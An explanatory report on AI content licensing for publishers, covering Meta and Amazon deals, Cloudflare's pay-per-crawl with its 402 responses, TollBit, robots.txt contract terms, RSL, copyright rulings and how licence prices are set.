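Meta made seven deals in December 2025 with publishers including CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and USA Today, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, followed in March 2026. Meta and News Corp confirmed the agreement but not the reported fee, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*. MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026) reports a deal with Newsmax in July, and Condé Nast's deal became public in November.

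| Agreement | Reported fee | What the AI company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and the New York Times | $20–25 million a year | Train models; show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa |
| Amazon and Reach | Depends on use | Use the content for its Nova AI model and Alexa |
| Meta and News Corp | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Train models; use the content to answer people's questions |
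| Meta and People Inc. | Not disclosed | "All-you-can-eat" access, in People Inc.'s words |

People Inc. reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. It didn't say how much came from each.

Under its all-you-can-eat deal with Meta, People Inc. would earn nothing more if Meta's crawler doubled its visits, unless the publisher negotiated a new contract. Reach's income could rise with the use of its content, but not necessarily with crawler visits, because one visit can supply many answers or none.

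Few publishers have deals like these. A tracker cited in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) had logged 99 AI licensing deals by September. In July, Cloudflare counted more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies. It expects that licensing won't make up for the income publishers have lost from referrals and advertising. The largest publishing groups get most of the direct deals, according to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026).

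### Pay-per-crawl

A site that is too small to negotiate with Amazon could instead charge every bot the same price per page. Cloudflare's *AI Crawl Control* documentation describes how its system, Pay Per Crawl, does this:

1. A crawler requests a page.
2. Cloudflare's network withholds the page. It answers with status code 402, which means "Payment Required", and a price.
3. If the crawler's operator accepts the price, the crawler requests the page again. This request states the price and carries a Web Bot Auth signature, which proves who runs the bot.
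4. Cloudflare delivers the page, records the charge, bills the operator and pays the publisher.

The important part of the answer in step 2 is two lines long:

```
HTTP/2 402
crawler-price: USD 0.01
```

A crawler can skip a step by stating in its first request the most it will pay. Crawlers are never charged for failed requests or for reading robots.txt. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's guide, *Cloudflare’s New Economic Model to Address AI Web Scraping*, explains that the owner can also let some crawlers in for free and block others.

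TollBit instead redirects AI bots from a publisher's pages to a separate address on the same site, where they receive a notice that the content requires authorisation. An AI developer who wants the content can sign up with TollBit and pay the rates the publisher has set.

Amazon also sells a charging system, though that doesn't mean Amazonbot pays other websites. Amazon's cloud division lets customers bill bots for each request and receive the money in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar.

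None of these systems can force a company to pay. An operator that dislikes the price can decline to pay and go without the page, and a bot that passes for a person is never quoted a price.

#### Has anyone paid?

Cloudflare released Pay Per Crawl to a limited group of customers in July 2025 and still described it as a private beta in its documentation in August 2026. Rijo reports that Cloudflare hasn't named any crawler that pays through the service or said what share of the payments it keeps.

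TollBit sent more than 2.6 billion bot visits to its paywall in the first half of 2026, or about 1.3 billion a quarter. Akamai's *No Free Crawls* (2025), which announced the company's partnership with TollBit, gave an earlier figure of roughly 450 million a quarter. TollBit doesn't publish how many of these visits led to a payment. If each of the 2.6 billion had brought in a tenth of a cent, the lowest price Cloudflare allows, the total would have been $2.6 million. Divided equally among TollBit's roughly 1,400 publisher sites, that is about $310 a month each.

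*I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a small test in which Claude, Anthropic's assistant, paid to read a page on Mohanadasan's site. The payment method therefore works, but he set up the test himself, so it doesn't show that an AI company would choose to pay a stranger's website.

Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, backs Cloudflare's system, but Marc McCollum of the company said it wasn't obvious that AI companies would be willing to pay per crawl, according to Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They've Struggled to Block* (2025). According to the same article, selling access can also create legal problems for the website. For example, a forum may not own the copyright in its members' posts, and some US states let people opt out of the sale of their personal data.

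#### What would a million requests earn?

Suppose a site receives one million AI bot requests a month and charges one cent for each, the price in Cloudflare's example. If every bot pays, the site earns:

1,000,000 × $0.01 = $10,000 a month

If the bots pay for only one request in a hundred, it earns $100.

The first figure is too optimistic even if every operator is willing to pay, because charging for requests gives operators a reason to make fewer of them. On Cloudflare's network, more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots fetches unchanged pages, and a company paying per page would try to avoid those requests.

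| What the bots do | Paid requests | Income at $0.01 | Income at $0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for every request | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Pay, but skip the half that bring nothing new | 500,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Pay for one request in a hundred | 10,000 | $100 | $10 |

Cloudflare would take an undisclosed share of each amount. The lowest amount, $10, would still cover the server costs of a million small pages at the prices assumed earlier, but it wouldn't pay for any journalism. The site would also have refused 990,000 requests, some of which might have led to a mention in an AI answer.

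### Published terms

A publisher can also state its price in a contract, link to the contract from robots.txt, and argue that any company whose bot keeps reading the site owes that price.

#### The Search Only Contract

51Degrees' robots.txt tool can add a link to the Search Only Contract, written by Rosewell's campaign group, Movement for an Open Web. With the web address replaced by a description, the lines look like this:

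```
User-Agent: *
# Terms (address of the contract)
TDL: (address of the contract)
Allow: /
```

The contract allows some uses for free, such as ordinary search, and sets a price for AI uses. 51Degrees says publishers can block the AI crawlers they never want and admit the others at the contract's price. It suggests keeping records of each crawler's visits as evidence for an invoice.

"TDL" isn't a standard robots.txt command, so a crawler that knows only the standard will skip that line, along with the comment above it. It will then read "Allow: /", which allows every crawler to visit the whole site.

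#### RSL and the Internet Licensing Collective

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that websites can use to publish licensing terms in a form software can read. A "License" line in robots.txt gives the address of a separate file, which lists the permitted uses and the payment for each. A publisher could ask for money each time a bot fetches a page or an AI product uses it in an answer.

The group behind RSL also negotiates for publishers collectively, and is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective. In November 2026 it announced Yahoo as its first customer, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). Yahoo pays one fee, linked to revenue, to use members' content in its AI search engine, Scout, and the collective divides the money among publishers. Deck (2026), in an excerpt under the same title,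 says that a publisher's share depends on how much of its content Yahoo uses and whether Yahoo credits it. A publisher might earn less when Yahoo uses its article to check a fact than when Yahoo shows the article in an answer.

This could let small publishers license their content without negotiating their own deals. On the day of the announcement, Mather Economics, an analytics company, used an economic model to estimate that collective licences could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Neither side has disclosed what Yahoo pays, so outsiders can't compare the estimate with a real fee.

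Yahoo owes the money because it signed an agreement, so its case doesn't show that a company without one can owe money because of a line in robots.txt.

#### Why the terms may not bind a bot's operator

A contract needs agreement from both sides. A person who clicks "I accept" has clearly agreed, but a crawler only downloads a text file, and its operator may not know that the terms exist.

American courts have faced the same problem with human visitors. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that the shop had only linked to at the bottom of its pages. But in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), another appeals court held a company to a database's terms because the company had seen them repeatedly and kept taking the data. A publisher would therefore have a better case if it sent its terms to Amazon or Meta and could show that the bots kept visiting.

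Copyright law can still defeat such a claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim by the social network X that the data company Bright Data had broken X's terms by copying public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to use its terms to create a private version of copyright. X didn't own its users' posts, so a publisher that owns its articles might do better.

Enforcing terms also costs money. According to Bloomberg Government, LinkedIn sued Proxycurl, a start-up it accused of copying millions of profiles. Proxycurl closed within months and blamed LinkedIn's "unlimited war chest". A small publisher that sued Amazon or Meta would have far less money than the company it was suing.

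Meta has published terms of its own that could weaken publishers' claims. *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that publishers fear the new Commercial Terms, which cover business users' websites, would force them either to let Meta use their sites without payment or to lose their audience on its platforms. After they protested, Meta moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November 2026. It says the terms don't change how it crawls and that site owners can still use robots.txt. A publisher that keeps a business account under these terms would have accepted them much more clearly than an AI company accepts a website's terms when its crawler finds a link to them in robots.txt.

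### Does collecting public pages for AI need permission?

If an AI company needs permission to copy a page, the publisher can ask for money in return. Otherwise, the publisher has to offer something else the company wants, such as reliable access or pages behind a paywall. Whether the company needs permission depends on the country, and appeals could change several of the rulings below.

In the United States, whether websites can make AI companies pay depends mainly on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. In June 2025, a federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had given too little evidence of harm to their sales. He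 added that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases. In February, a Delaware court had rejected a fair use defense from a company that copied Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a rival product. These cases were about books and legal summaries, so whether fair use covers crawled web pages is still open to dispute. Ignoring robots.txt may not be illegal by itself. In December 2025, a New York judge dismissed a claim that OpenAI had illegally bypassed an access control by ignoring the file. Like Rosewell, he compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign.

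In the United Kingdom, a company generally needs permission to copy copyrighted pages for a commercial AI product, because the exception for computer analysis of texts covers only non-commercial research. The permission rule may not cover copying done abroad. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it lacked evidence that the training happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also ruled that the finished model wasn't an illegal copy, since it didn't store Getty's pictures. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not change the permission rule, but it required the government to report on copyright and AI by March 2026.

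EU law lets companies copy web pages for automated analysis, including AI training, if they have lawful access to the pages and the owner hasn't opted out. For online content, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. Amazon has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits it to following robots.txt. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court decided that a photo agency's opt-out, written in ordinary language, hadn't been machine-readable in 2021, so a link to a contract may protect a publisher less well than a plain "Disallow" line in robots.txt.

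Publishers have the strongest legal position in the EU, if they have clearly refused the bots. Their position is least certain in the United States, where Amazon and Meta are based.

### What sets the price of a licence?

The value of a licence depends on more than the number of visits. In the 51Degrees study, Amazon's and Meta's bots made about 7% of the three billion visits, or 210 million. At one cent per visit, the two companies would owe all the websites together $2.1 million. If each visit covered ten pages and the sites charged a cent per page, the bill would be $21 million, about as much as Amazon alone pays the New York Times in a year. Neither sum is a forecast, because the ten pages are an invented figure and the three billion visits may be only a sample. Some of the visits may also have been to publishers that already had a licence.

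Paying per visit would reward some sites that AI companies have little reason to pay. At one cent a page, Amazon would owe PatronView's owner $35,100 a month for the 3.51 million pages Amazon's search crawler would read there. Amazon would more likely stop reading the site than pay. Amazon agreed to pay The New York Times $20 million a year without any published target for visits. At one cent a page, the Times would need two billion paid page reads a year to earn that much.

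An AI company has more reason to pay for content it can't easily replace, so a site that repeats facts available elsewhere has less to sell, however often bots visit it. Davies links Meta's deals to the spread of its assistant, Muse, whose users ask about local news, sport and politics in each new country. David Buttle, a publishing consultant, told her that Condé Nast's writing about products could support Meta's shopping features.

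Some newer schemes try to pay publishers for the use of their content instead of for bot visits. In the Cloudflare blog post *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value" because a bot might fetch one page once and cite it in thousands of answers, but fetch another repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare is testing a system in which the AI search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its results. Google has been expanding a "pay-per-value" scheme, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). Mohanadasan complains that Google gives publishers a monthly figure with no calculation behind it.

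Publishers who want to charge AI companies by use can't measure that use themselves, because their logs don't show what a company does with a page after its bot collects it. The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition is developing a common way to report use, which Benjamin says could support a future marketplace. Until publishers can check such reports, they have to trust the AI companies' own counts. Their logs can still help in a negotiation. If Amazonbot had collected a publisher's articles every week for a year, Amazon would find it hard to argue that it has no interest in them.
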